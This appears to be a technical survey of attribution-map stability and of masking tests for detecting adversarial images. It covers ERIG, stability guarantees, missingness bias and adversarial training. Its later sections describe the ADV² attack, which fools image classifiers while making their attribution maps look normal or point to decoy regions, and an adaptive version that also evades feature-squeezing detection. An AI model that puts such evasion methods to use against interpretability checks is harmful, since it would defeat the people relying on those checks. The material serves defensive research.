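The attribution shift needs adjusting if masking sets pixels to IG's baseline, because their new attributions are automatically zero and the shift includes all the attribution they had before. In the cat-and-dog classifier, masking pixel 1 changes the map from (3, 1, −1.2) to (0, 1, −1.2). The shift is 3, even though the other pixels' attributions did not change. An image with very concentrated attributions, such as one with an adversarial patch, would show a large shift for this reason alone.

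The experimenter should therefore measure the shift only over the pixels that remain visible. This shift is always zero for a linear score. In the earlier two-feature example, F = 1 − 2(x₁ + x₂) + 5x₁x₂, both features have an attribution of 0.5 at (1, 1). After masking x₁, the attribution of x₂ becomes −2, a shift of 2.5.

Completeness explains this number. When both maps explain the same score, the attributions of the visible pixels fall by a total of

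F(x) − F(masked x) − (the original attributions of the masked pixels)

In the example, the score drops from 2 to −1 and the masked feature had an attribution of 0.5, so the visible pixels' attributions must fall by a total of 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. These attributions have to change whenever the drop in score differs from the masked feature's attribution. Comparing this change in clean and adversarial images would show whether attacks rely more on interactions between pixels. Larger scores generally produce larger attributions, so the experimenter should also divide the change by the total size of the original attributions.

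The comparison should include images whose labels change. Keeping only images with unchanged labels would, for example, remove almost all the CW images in Jha and colleagues' ImageNet experiments and leave a few unusually stable ones. Images whose labels change can be kept if both maps are computed for the original class, since the maps are then comparable.

### Other measures of map stability

Researchers who evaluate attribution methods have their own measures of how much a map moves. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* uses three of them. Each takes the worst case over all perturbed copies x̃ in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than r:

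- Maximum sensitivity is the largest Euclidean distance between the maps of x and x̃.
- The local Lipschitz estimate is the largest value of that distance divided by the distance between x and x̃.
- Relative input stability is the largest ratio between the percentage change in the map and the percentage change in the input.

Lower values mean greater stability. The paper's three formulas, as written, do not require the predicted label to stay the same, but its search for especially damaging perturbations does.

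The experimenters could not check every perturbation, so they took the worst of 50 random ones for each of 100 ImageNet images, with r = 0.1, which gives only a lower bound on the true worst case. This sampling also makes the Lipschitz estimate and the maximum sensitivity almost redundant, because the random perturbations all have nearly the same length. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and changing each by a random amount of up to 0.1 produces a perturbation with a length very close to 22.4. The reported Lipschitz estimates for ResNet-101 equal the maximum sensitivities divided by about 22.4, apart from rounding.

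The paper's own method, ERIG, is a modified form of IG designed to produce more stable maps. It follows the same path from baseline to input and, at each step, divides the change in score among the features. The share wᵢ of a feature with gradient gᵢ is

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

The shares are positive and sum to 1. A higher temperature τ makes them more equal, so a sudden jump in one gradient has less effect on the map. The paper proves an upper bound on how much changes in the shares can move the map, and this bound falls as τ rises. The proof assumes that gradients change smoothly, which is not strictly true of ReLU networks.

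| Network | Method | Maximum sensitivity | Relative input stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | IG | 0.687 | 30.3 |
| ResNet-101 | ERIG | 0.000086 | 1.07 |
| ViT-Base | IG | 0.468 | 20.6 |
| ViT-Base | ERIG | 0.00030 | 4.95 |

On ViT-Base, ERIG is about 1,600 times better than IG on maximum sensitivity but only 4 times better on relative input stability. Much of the 1,600-fold difference probably reflects the scale of the maps. If a method spreads a score change of 10 evenly over 150,528 values, the map has a Euclidean length of about 0.026. If it assigns the whole change to a single value, the length is 10. A spread-out map can therefore change little in absolute terms even when it changes a lot relative to its own size.

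The paper reports that ERIG is on average about 55 times more stable on ImageNet than the next-best method. This average includes the two measures that depend on scale. On relative input stability alone, ERIG is about 7 times more stable on average, ranging from 1.4 times on ViT-Base to 12.7 times on DeiT3, another vision transformer.

As the paper acknowledges, a stable map isn't necessarily useful. A method that gave every image the same map would be perfectly stable but explain nothing. ERIG beat the strongest alternatives by an average of only 0.44% on tests of how well the methods rank pixels. Jha and colleagues' procedure uses the ranking and signs of the attributions, not their size, so replacing IG with a more stable method might not change its results much.

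Another common measure is the overlap between the top k features of the two maps:

Overlap = (number of features in the top k of both maps) / k

Top-k overlap ignores scale but can exaggerate small changes near the cut-off. If two attributions change from (0.50, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.50), the top-1 overlap is zero although the map has barely changed. A change from (10, 1) to (2, 1) is much larger, but the overlap is 1. The formula does not require the label to stay the same, but an experimenter can add that condition.

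### Guarantees for masked images

Other work provides guarantees about masking instead of average results. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, divide each image into 64 patches, keep those with the highest attributions, and hide the rest. They call the selection stable if the predicted class stays the same when more patches are revealed. In one example, a vision transformer correctly classifies a goldfish from the top 25% of the patches, but predicts "axolotl" when it is shown one more patch.

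They compute the attribution map once and hold it fixed, so "stability" here, as in Jha and colleagues' work, means that the prediction stays the same when the mask changes. The test measures whether the label changes and does not require an unchanged label for an input to be included.

Xue and colleagues consider two limited forms of stability. A selection is incrementally stable with radius r if revealing any r additional patches leaves the prediction unchanged. It is decrementally stable with radius r if, starting from the whole image, hiding any r patches outside the selection leaves the prediction unchanged. Checking every combination would take too long, so they modify the classifier to obtain a guarantee.

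The modified classifier averages the original classifier's predictions over many copies of the image, in which each patch is visible with probability λ. Hiding one more patch affects only the copies in which it was visible, which are a share λ of the total. Each class's probability can therefore change by at most λ. If the two most likely classes have average probabilities p₁ and p₂, the prediction is safe up to a radius of

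r = (p₁ − p₂) / 2λ

For example, if the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1 and λ is 1/8, r is 2.8, so changing any two patches cannot change the label. With λ = 1/2, r is 0.7 and there is no guarantee for even one patch. Since p₁ − p₂ cannot exceed 1, r is at most 1/(2λ), or four patches when λ is 1/8. A lower λ gives stronger guarantees, but the classifier receives less of each image and becomes less accurate. The drop in accuracy was especially large for ResNet-50.

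Decremental stability protects the selected patches from masking, whereas Jha and colleagues mask the most important pixels first. But the bound on the probabilities holds for any patch, so an r computed from the whole image also guarantees that hiding the r most important patches won't change the modified classifier's label. This gives a guaranteed minimum for the flip fraction, measured in patches. The guarantee would offer little protection against Jha and colleagues' masks if the masked pixels were scattered, since they could touch almost every patch.

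The guarantee is also of limited use for detecting attacks. It depends only on λ and the gap between the two probabilities, so a confidently classified adversarial image gets the same radius as a clean image classified with equal confidence. The guarantee is also conservative, since Xue and colleagues often had to change up to half of the image when they searched for mask changes that altered the prediction.

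In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) replace the all-or-nothing guarantee with a stability rate, the share of enlarged selections, with up to r extra patches, that leave the prediction unchanged. They estimate this rate by sampling enlarged selections at random and running the original classifier on each, so they don't need the averaged classifier. It takes 150 samples to be 90% confident that the estimate is within 10 percentage points of the true rate, whatever the size of the image.

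In the experiments, each image has 196 patches and the initial selection contains 49. With r = 10, about 93% of the possible enlarged selections add exactly 10 patches, because there are far more ways to choose 10 than fewer. The stability rate at r = 10 therefore mostly measures what happens when 10 random patches become visible.

Jin and colleagues also use sampling to test for complete stability. If 22 random selections all leave the prediction unchanged, one can be 90% confident that no more than 10% of the possible selections would change it. This is weaker than Xue and colleagues' guarantee, which rules out every change within the radius. An attacker who can choose the mask needs only one selection that changes the prediction, so an attack could succeed even when the stability rate is very high.

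On 2,000 ImageNet images, selections made with LIME and SHAP, which do not use gradients, had higher stability rates than those made with gradient-based methods such as IG. All of them did better than random selections. The differences were less clear for a language model. These experiments used ordinary inputs, but one could use the same sampling procedure to compare clean and adversarial images.

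## Why adversarial inputs are often less stable, and when they are not

Masking changes a label when the masked pixels contributed more than the prediction's margin. An adversarial image can therefore be fragile because its margin is small or because a few pixels contribute a lot. It can also be more stable than a clean image if the attack has pushed it far into the wrong class.

### The margin and the masked evidence

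If a linear score gives an image's margin, the gap between the predicted class and the runner-up, then masking a group of pixels lowers the margin by exactly the sum of their attributions. The label changes if the margin drops below zero.

| Image | Margin | Worth of the masked pixels | Margin after masking | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6 | 3 | 3 | Holds |
| Adversarial, just past the boundary | 1 | 2 | −1 | Changes |
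| Adversarial, high confidence | 12 | 4 | 8 | Holds |

Of the three images, only the one just past the decision boundary changes label, even though its masked pixels contribute the least. A changed label therefore doesn't prove that a few pixels were unusually important.

A linear score also shows how far past the decision boundary different attacks move an image. Suppose the clean image has a margin of 6 for the correct label. DeepFool moves it to the boundary and then 2% further, which gives the wrong label a margin of 0.12. CW with κ = 0 also stops near the boundary. PGD shifts every pixel by up to ε, which moves a linear score by as much as ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. If that product is 18, the wrong label ends up with a margin of 12. Doubling ε raises the margin to 30.

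Deep networks are not linear, so these numbers are only a guide. Still, if the margin account is right, DeepFool and CW images should be fragile, while BIM and PGD images should be stable, and more so at larger ε.

The masking experiments partly support this. DeepFool and CW images kept their labels least often in Jha and colleagues' ImageNet tests, and BIM images were the hardest to tell from clean ones in the sliding-mask tests. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* attributes the fragility of adversarial images in general to their closeness to decision boundaries, an explanation that fits its DeepFool results much better than its BIM results.

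Other results fit the margin account less well. On MNIST, CW images were the most stable of those produced by the four attacks. On ImageNet, PGD images changed label about twice as often as clean ones, which the margin account can explain only if their margins were not very large or if their top-ranked pixels contributed a lot to the margin. Adversarial patches probably contain such pixels. A patched image with a margin of 12 still changes label if the masked part of the patch contributed 15 to that margin.

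### When adversarial images change less than clean ones

Feature squeezing, a detection method that doesn't use masking, provides some of the best evidence for the margin account. It passes an image through simplifying filters and compares the network's predicted probabilities before and after. It flags the image if they differ by more than a threshold set on clean images, on the assumption that adversarial predictions are easier to disturb.

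In 2024, Bhusal and colleagues compared PASA with other detectors, including feature squeezing. The table shows its AUC against CW and against PGD at four strengths.

| Dataset and network | CW | PGD, ε = 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 | PGD, 32/255 | PGD, 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
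| CIFAR-100 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

On ImageNet, the AUC for PGD lies between 0.11 and 0.29. An AUC of 0.11 means that in 89% of random pairs of one clean and one PGD image, filtering changes the clean image's prediction more. The signal is strong, but the detector is based on the opposite assumption, that filtering changes the predictions of adversarial images more.

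The CIFAR-10 ResNet gives the cleanest comparison between CW and PGD, because the network and the detector are the same for both attacks. Feature squeezing works well on CW images (AUC 0.84), which should lie near the boundary, but its ranking of adversarial and natural images reverses for PGD. The effect of attack strength also matches the prediction in several cases. The AUC for PGD on MNIST drops from 0.90 to 0.48 as ε increases, and the AUC for BIM on the ImageNet ResNet drops from 0.50 to 0.15.

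There are exceptions. PGD images do not reverse on CIFAR-100 or on VGG-16. With FGSM on the ImageNet ResNet, the AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.81 as ε increases. A single large step in a curved network may not carry an image deep into any class, but this is a guess, since nobody seems to have measured the margins in these experiments.

Part of the reversal also comes from measuring probabilities, which barely respond to changes in a large margin. Filtering can therefore halve the margin of an image the model classifies very confidently without visibly changing the predicted probabilities. Low AUCs for feature squeezing show that the predictions for deep adversarial images are stable, but the underlying scores may still change.

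### Is the distance to the boundary enough?

*The Odds are Odd* (2019) describes a detector based on random noise. It reports an average Euclidean distance to the nearest decision boundary of 0.37 for adversarial images and 0.27 for natural ones. Since the natural images were slightly closer, the paper concludes that a simple difference in distance cannot explain why adversarial images are detectable.

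This is good evidence that the two groups differ in something besides distance, at least for the attack that produced those averages. The margin account could still hold for DeepFool and for CW with κ = 0, because both are designed to stop at the boundary.

Margin and distance to the decision boundary also differ. A margin of 6 puts the boundary 2 units away if the score falls by 3 per unit of distance, but only half a unit away if it falls by 12. The nearest boundary usually lies in a direction that an attacker has to search for. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) measured distances to the boundary on MNIST and on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps used in malware research. The distances were shortest in adversarial directions, longer in directions that lead from one class to another, and longest in random directions.

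Masking makes large changes to a few pixels, chosen because they support the predicted class. These changes follow neither the adversarial direction nor a random one, so a short distance to the nearest decision boundary isn't enough to determine how much masking an image can undergo before its predicted class changes.

### Three other explanations

Jha and colleagues explain the fragility by saying that the wrong decision depends on a few highly attributed pixels. If so, masking the top-ranked pixels should disrupt the decision much more than masking random ones, and the difference should be larger for adversarial images than for clean ones.

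Patches fit this description, but attacks that spread over the whole image may not. Bhusal and colleagues compared IG maps of clean ImageNet images with maps of their PGD versions, and saw positive attributions spread over more pixels in the adversarial images. This is weak evidence against concentration, because they judged the spread from heat maps and did not measure it. If they are right, Jha and colleagues' algorithm also masks more pixels in adversarial images.

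Another explanation is that the adversarial perturbation is a fine pattern that any disturbance breaks, wherever it falls. This is hard to distinguish from the margin explanation when the score is linear. If n weights have the same magnitude m, an attack of strength ε moves the score by εmn, while random noise of the same strength typically moves it by εm√n. With 10,000 pixels, the attack's effect is 100 times that of the noise, so the noise can rarely undo the attack unless the attack left a tiny margin. The two explanations differ in their predictions only for a nonlinear network, where a small disturbance might destroy the pattern's effect even when the margin is large.

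Feature squeezing also tests whether adversarial predictions depend on fragile patterns, since filtering should damage a fine pattern. The results for CW on the CIFAR-10 ResNet are consistent with this explanation. The PGD results on ImageNet are evidence against it, because those adversarial predictions were more stable under filtering than clean ones.

Bhusal and colleagues favour the idea that adversarial images lie off the data distribution, where training did not shape the network's behaviour. They used t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar points together, to project the internal features of 10,000 images and their FGSM versions onto a plane. The two groups occupied the same regions on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the adversarial images mostly fell outside the clean images' regions. The CIFAR-10 result tentatively supports their idea, though t-SNE does not preserve distances reliably.

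A bigger problem is that this explanation fits either outcome. Bhusal and colleagues use it to explain both why noise disturbs adversarial images more than clean ones on MNIST and why it disturbs them less on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also say that strongly perturbed CIFAR-10 images change little because they lie far from the decision boundary, which repeats the margin account. Testing the idea separately would require a measure of distance from the training data that does not depend on the network's scores.

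The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Clean and adversarial images with equal margins | Masking top-ranked or random pixels | Light filtering or noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small margin | Change label about equally often | No prediction specific to attacks | Mostly affects images near the boundary |
| Concentration | Adversarial images change more often | Top-ranked pixels matter far more, especially in adversarial images | Little effect |
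| Fine pattern | Adversarial images change more often | Both work about equally well on adversarial images | Often restores the original label |
| Off the distribution | May differ in either direction | No clear prediction | May differ in either direction |

More than one explanation can be right. Small margins probably explain much of the fragility of DeepFool images, and concentration probably explains much of the fragility of patched images.

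### When the black pixels change the label

All of these explanations are based on the assumption that masking only removes evidence. But a photograph with blacked-out patches is also an unusual input, and the network may respond to the patches themselves. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call the resulting errors missingness bias.

They divided ImageNet photographs into 16 × 16 pixel squares and removed squares in three orders: most salient first, least salient first, and random. They compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with ViT-S, a small vision transformer, on 10,000 images. They blacked out the removed squares for ResNet-50. For ViT-S they dropped the matching tokens, so the network received fewer tokens and no black squares.

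ResNet-50 changed its predictions quickly in all three orders, even when the least relevant squares were removed first. In one example, it classified a masked flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were black. With half of each image removed at random, its predictions across the dataset shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle", which a grid of black squares somewhat resembles. ViT-S mostly kept its original predictions, and when it changed them, the new label was usually related to the old one.

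Jain and colleagues also ran a control similar to the random-mask control missing from the 2019 experiments, though only on clean images. They masked the squares that LIME ranked highest, then repeated the test with random rankings. On ResNet-50, masking by random rankings changed labels about as fast as masking by the network's own LIME ranking. On ViT-S with dropped tokens, using the network's own ranking changed labels much faster than using random ones. The bias also appeared in VGG-16 and in Inception v3, the network that Jha and colleagues used for their patch experiments.

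It is unclear whether black pixels caused the label changes in 2019. Jha and colleagues masked 0.4% of the image on ImageNet, slightly less than the 0.5% that a single 16 × 16 square covers in a 224 × 224 image, and the clearest effects in the ResNet-50 experiments came from removing a quarter or half of the image. But scattered black dots create many more edges than one square of the same area, and a third of the clean photographs changed label at the 0.4% level. Nobody has measured how many of those changes the dots themselves caused.

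Even a random mask can bias the comparison. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, notes that a random pattern of holes can add misleading information, so random removal sometimes changes a network's predictions more than orderly removal. If top-ranked pixels cluster on an object while random ones scatter, the two masks differ in shape as well as in the importance of the pixels they remove.

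### Retraining, other fills and dropped tokens

One remedy is to retrain the network on masked images so that it is used to inputs with missing regions. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half the squares removed. It then kept its predictions much better when squares were masked, and its own LIME ranking beat the random ones. Retraining made little difference to ViT-S, which already handled dropped tokens.

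Retraining has a serious drawback for studying attacks, because an adversarial image exploits one particular set of weights and the retrained network has different ones. The old adversarial images might not fool the retrained network, and tests with new ones would only show how that network behaves. A defender could still deploy the retrained network and run the masking test on it, but the results would not explain those from 2019.

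Changing what fills the masked region leaves the network unchanged but helps less. Jain and colleagues tried the dataset's mean colour, one random colour per image and a random colour for every pixel, and ResNet-50 behaved much as it had with black. Blurring reduced the bias without removing it. Blurred regions also leak information, and the researchers could still roughly recognise images that were blurred all over. In an adversarial image, blurring also smooths away some of the perturbation, so the label may change because the attack was damaged rather than because evidence about the object was lost.

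Vision transformers offer the simplest way around the problem, because an experimenter can drop tokens without filling anything in. To choose which tokens to drop, the experimenter could add up the IG attributions within each token's image patch and take those with the highest totals. Dropping every token that contains a masked pixel could delete most of the image if those pixels were scattered.

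Blacking out pixels is riskier than dropping tokens, even on a transformer. With black squares, ViT-S showed less bias than ResNet-50, but more than it did with dropped tokens. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly labels "tumor". When irrelevant parts are blacked out, the label changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible.

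They measure the bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class on masked and on clean images:

Bias = Σₖ qₖ ln(qₖ / pₖ)

Here pₖ is the share of clean images that the network assigns to class k, and qₖ is the share after masking. If the network labels half of the clean scans "tumor" and half "healthy", but labels 90% of the masked scans "healthy", the bias is 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2), or about 0.37. If masking instead flipped every prediction, the shares would stay equal and the bias would be zero. The bias therefore measures drift towards particular classes but can be low even when predictions are unstable, so it complements the survival share and cannot replace it.

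Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias without retraining the network. Their method, MCal, replaces the class scores z with Wz + b, and fits W and b so that predictions on masked images match the network's predictions on the clean originals. In medical tests on images, text and tables, it often matched or outperformed retraining. They recommend fitting a separate correction for each masking level, since the bias depends on how much of the input is missing.

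MCal could help show whether black pixels explain the label changes in clean photographs. One would fit it on clean images, then repeat the masking test on separate clean images and on adversarial ones. With ImageNet's thousand classes, however, W and b contain just over a million numbers and could easily overfit. Sridhar and colleagues suggest using only the diagonal of W in such cases. MCal might also hide some changes caused by lost evidence, because it is fitted to keep the network's label the same under masking.

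### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, might also make attributions more stable. For a simple network H(w · x), the gradient is H′(w · x) times the weights w, so it changes slowly if H has low curvature. When the input changes by a length d, the gradient map changes by at most the maximum of |H″| times ‖w‖² times d. Training that flattens the network's response around each image should therefore make the map more stable.

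Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, tested this on FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes. They trained one network normally, one adversarially, and one adversarially with an extra block that blurs the network's internal feature maps. They compared the networks on 1,000 clean images per dataset that all three classified correctly.

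Adversarial training made the maps sparser, and it made them more similar before and after random noise. But it worsened relative output stability, which divides the relative change in the map by the change in the class scores, so lower values are better. The table shows the IG results. Sparsity is a Gini index, which is 0 if every pixel has an equal share of the attribution and close to 1 if a few pixels hold nearly all of it.

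| Dataset | Sparsity: normal | Sparsity: adversarial | Output stability: normal | Output stability: adversarial | Output stability: adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 0.77 | 0.83 | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 |
| ImageNette | 0.63 | 0.66 | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |

They take the higher values to mean that explanations can fluctuate even when the scores barely change. Some of the increase may come from the ratio itself. Suppose noise changes a map by 10% and the scores by 2, for a ratio of 5. If adversarial training reduces these changes to 6% and 1, the ratio rises to 6, although the map is steadier. The increase on ImageNette is also very small. Blurring the feature maps recovers part of the loss, but the normally trained network still has the best value in all three rows.

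The most relevant result for masking comes from ROAD, a test of how quickly accuracy falls as the top-ranked pixels are removed. A higher score means a faster fall. After adversarial training, the score with IG rose from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33 to 0.40 on ImageNette, and stayed about the same on FashionMNIST (0.32 and 0.31). Adversarial training can thus make a clean image's map steadier under noise while making its prediction more sensitive to losing its top-ranked pixels. If it does, a masking detector would raise more false alarms on an adversarially trained network.

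The effect of adversarial training on attacked images is unknown, because Bhusal and colleagues did not mask any. The margin account suggests that an attack with a fixed budget would push images less far into the wrong class on an adversarially trained network, so the successful ones would be more fragile. The gap between clean and adversarial images could then widen or narrow. Black pixels would still be a problem, since Jain and colleagues found missingness bias in an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as well.

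*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) shows that stochastic gradient descent, the ordinary training procedure, can produce steadier maps with almost no extra computation. Attributions based on a transformer's attention weights often don't get this benefit. These weights must sum to 1, which limits how they can change. Replacing the standard attention formula with a kernel-based one restored the benefit.

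*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) cautions that most methods of training for stable maps preserve the shape of the explanation under attack but do not ensure that the network uses the right features. For example, a network that always relied on the background could have perfectly stable maps.

### A fair comparison

An experiment to separate these explanations would first match clean and adversarial images by margin. CW makes this fairly easy because κ sets roughly how far the target class must lead. For each clean image with a margin of 6, the experimenter could attack another image with κ = 6 and check the resulting margin. The margins should be computed from raw class scores, since confident images have nearly identical probabilities.

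Pairing images individually is better than matching group averages. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) found that the distance to the nearest boundary varies widely among the images in a dataset, so two groups with the same average could still contain very different images. Recording that distance alongside the margin would show whether images with equal margins are at different distances from the boundary.

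Some attacks will produce images with no good match among clean images. Few clean images have margins as small as those of DeepFool images, and those few are probably ambiguous photographs. Strong PGD images may have larger margins than any clean image. The experimenter should therefore run CW at several values of κ and PGD at several values of ε, exclude failed attacks, and report each level separately. Pooling the levels could hide a real effect, because fragile and stable adversarial images would offset each other.

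Every image should then lose the same number of pixels, however many positive attributions it has. The experimenter should compare masking the top-ranked pixels with masking random pixels and with applying a mask made for a different image. The mask from a different image is clustered like a real one but unrelated to what the network relies on in the image being tested, which addresses the objection that randomly masked pixels form a pattern of their own.

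Two invented results show how to read the outcome. The percentages are shares of images whose label changes.

| Images | Top-ranked pixels masked | Borrowed mask | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| Adversarial, result A | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| Adversarial, result B | 70% | 25% | 45 points |

A study without the borrowed mask would find the same 40-point gap between clean and adversarial images in both cases. In result A, adversarial images are fragile under any mask, and the attribution ranking adds no more than it does for clean images. In result B, the wrong decision depends on the top-ranked pixels. With 1,000 separate images for each percentage, the standard error of the contrast between 45 and 10 points would be about 3 points at most, so the experiment could easily distinguish the two results.

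The experimenter should repeat the test with black, mean-colour and blurred fills on a convolutional network, and with dropped tokens on a vision transformer. It would also help to record the new label whenever masking changes it. If an attacked image of a yawl is classified as a yawl again, masking has probably disrupted the attack, but if the new label is "crossword puzzle", the masked patches themselves more likely caused the change.

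## Attacks that aim to keep attributions looking normal

Most masking and noise experiments use attacks that aim only to change the label. An attacker who expects someone to check the image can add another aim:

- Make the attribution map look like the clean image's map.
- Keep the wrong label when the defender masks the top-ranked pixels.
- Keep the number that a detector computes within its normal range for clean images.

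An attacker can make an attribution map look normal without making the image's label stable under masking. If the same pixels rank highest in a clean image and an adversarial one, and contribute equally to both scores, that part of the map looks normal. But masking those pixels can still change the adversarial image's label if its margin is small. An adversarial image with a large margin could keep its label even if its map looked very odd.

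### ADV²: a wrong label with a normal map

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, pursued the first aim. They had in mind systems that show a person an attribution map with each prediction, in the hope that a strange map will expose an attack. Their own attack, ADV², assumes full knowledge of the classifier and the attribution method. It minimises the sum of two losses:

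−log fₜ(x) + λ‖g(x) − m‖²

Here fₜ(x) is the probability of the attacker's target class, g(x) is the altered image's attribution map, and m is the map the attacker wants, usually that of the clean image. λ sets how much weight matching the map gets, and no pixel may change by more than ε. The first loss is 0.69 when the target class has a probability of 50%, but only 0.01 at 99%. Once that probability is high, the attacker can therefore use most of the remaining optimization to bring g(x) closer to m.

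Zhang and colleagues attacked four attribution methods:

- The gradient method measures how steeply the class's probability changes with each pixel.
- Class activation mapping (CAM) adds up the feature maps of the network's last convolutional layer, giving more weight to those that count more towards the class.
- RTS uses a second network, trained in advance, to predict the map in one pass.
- MASK searches for a small part of the image whose replacement with noise sharply lowers the class's probability.

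MASK is itself an occlusion method. It is awkward to attack because it finds each map by optimisation, so the attacker has to run one optimisation inside another.

Zhang and colleagues attacked two networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169. For each, they used 1,000 ImageNet images that the network had classified correctly and chose target classes at random. The last two columns of the table show the average per-pixel difference between the attacked image's map and the clean image's map on ResNet-50.

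| Attribution method | ADV² success, ResNet-50 | ADV² success, DenseNet-169 | Map distance, PGD | Map distance, ADV² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 100% | 100% | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| CAM | 100% | 100% | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| MASK | 98% | 96% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| RTS | 100% | 100% | 0.22 | 0.01 |

ADV² reduced the map distance by 60% to 95% and almost always produced the chosen label. Confidence in the wrong class was at least 0.98 in every setting, so the attacker did not need to use images near the decision boundary.

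The researchers also measured overlap with the intersection-over-union (IoU) score, which is the number of pixels that both maps highlight divided by the number that at least one highlights. For MASK on ResNet-50, the IoU with the clean map was 0.21 after PGD and 0.65 after ADV². For RTS, it was 0.29 after PGD and 0.93 after ADV². The score after ADV² exceeded 0.5 for all four methods and was lowest for the gradient.

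Following a convention from object detection, they count a map as plausible if its IoU exceeds 0.5. This standard is loose, since two highlighted regions of equal size with an IoU of 0.5 share only two thirds of their area. That overlap may still be enough to mislead a person, who has no clean map for comparison.

A person could notice a wrong label on an ordinary photograph. Medical images are a more realistic case because the correct label is rarely obvious, so Zhang and colleagues attacked a competition-winning classifier that sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven diseases. The IoU was above 0.62 for all four attribution methods.

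The MASK result is the closest to Jha and colleagues' masking test. MASK searches for the pixels that most weaken a prediction when covered. If the clean and adversarial maps match, a defender may have to cover about as much of the image to undermine the wrong label as the right one. But the experiment only compares maps and does not test how masking affects the labels. MASK also fills the covered pixels with noise and finds them by searching, whereas Jha and colleagues black out pixels chosen by their IG ranking.

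### Decoy maps

The attacker can also choose a map unrelated to the clean image. Zhang and colleagues drew a rectangle or circle at a random place in each image and used it as the target map. On ResNet-50, the attack still produced the chosen label for 99% to 100% of images.

| Attribution method | Distance from the attacker's map | Distance from the clean map |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.10 | 0.16 |
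| CAM | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| MASK | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| RTS | 0.07 | 0.49 |

The resulting maps were closer to the random shape than to the clean map in every case, though only slightly for the gradient. In a second version, the target was the map of an unrelated image from another class, and the success rate was again 100%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that an attribution map only partly describes what the classifier does, so an attacker can manipulate the map and the prediction separately. They call this the prediction-interpretation gap. They suggest the gap exists because each attribution method captures one aspect of the network. For example, CAM uses the network's internal features, while MASK uses only the relation between input and prediction.

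Decoy maps threaten a masking test more directly than normal-looking ones. If an attacker can shift the highest attributions to an irrelevant corner of the image, the defender will black out that corner and leave the pixels that cause the wrong label untouched. It is unclear how well this would work against IG, because completeness requires its attributions to sum to the difference in class score between the input and the baseline.

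### Transfer between attribution methods

An image that ADV² has fitted to one attribution method usually looks suspicious under another. The table shows map distances on ResNet-50, with a row for each method the defender used and a column for each method the attacker targeted.

| Defender's method | No target (PGD) | Gradient | CAM | MASK | RTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
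| CAM | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| MASK | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| RTS | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.01 |

Zhang and colleagues describe transfer as low, which is mostly right. Images fitted to MASK did worse than ordinary PGD images under the other three methods (gradient, CAM and RTS). But images fitted to any of those three had MASK maps closer to the clean ones than those of PGD images, and images fitted to CAM also did fairly well under RTS.

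Because of this, the first defence Zhang and colleagues propose is to compute several attribution maps with different methods. They point out that the methods often disagree even on clean images, so a defender needs a way to decide which disagreements are suspicious. They also note that an attacker who knows which methods the defender uses can add a loss for each. They leave both problems to later work.

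Their second defence is to train the attribution method on ADV² images to give a clean image and its attacked copy different maps. When they tried this with RTS, ADV² could no longer produce convincing maps, and the maps of clean images hardly changed. The retrained RTS also responded more strongly to random noise that made the classifier go wrong. But this defence needs an attribution method with trainable parameters. The gradient method and IG have none of their own, so a defender would have to change the classifier instead.

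### Evading a detector as well

A detector that does not use attribution maps can still catch an attack that keeps the map looking normal. Zhang and colleagues tested this with feature squeezing, the filter-based detector. They then added the third aim listed above, evading the detector, to the attacker's objective. The table shows the share of adversarial images detected on ResNet-50.

| Filter | PGD | ADV² on MASK | Adaptive ADV² on MASK | ADV² on RTS | Adaptive ADV² on RTS |
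|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-bit colour | 92% | 84% | 12% | 94% | 29% |
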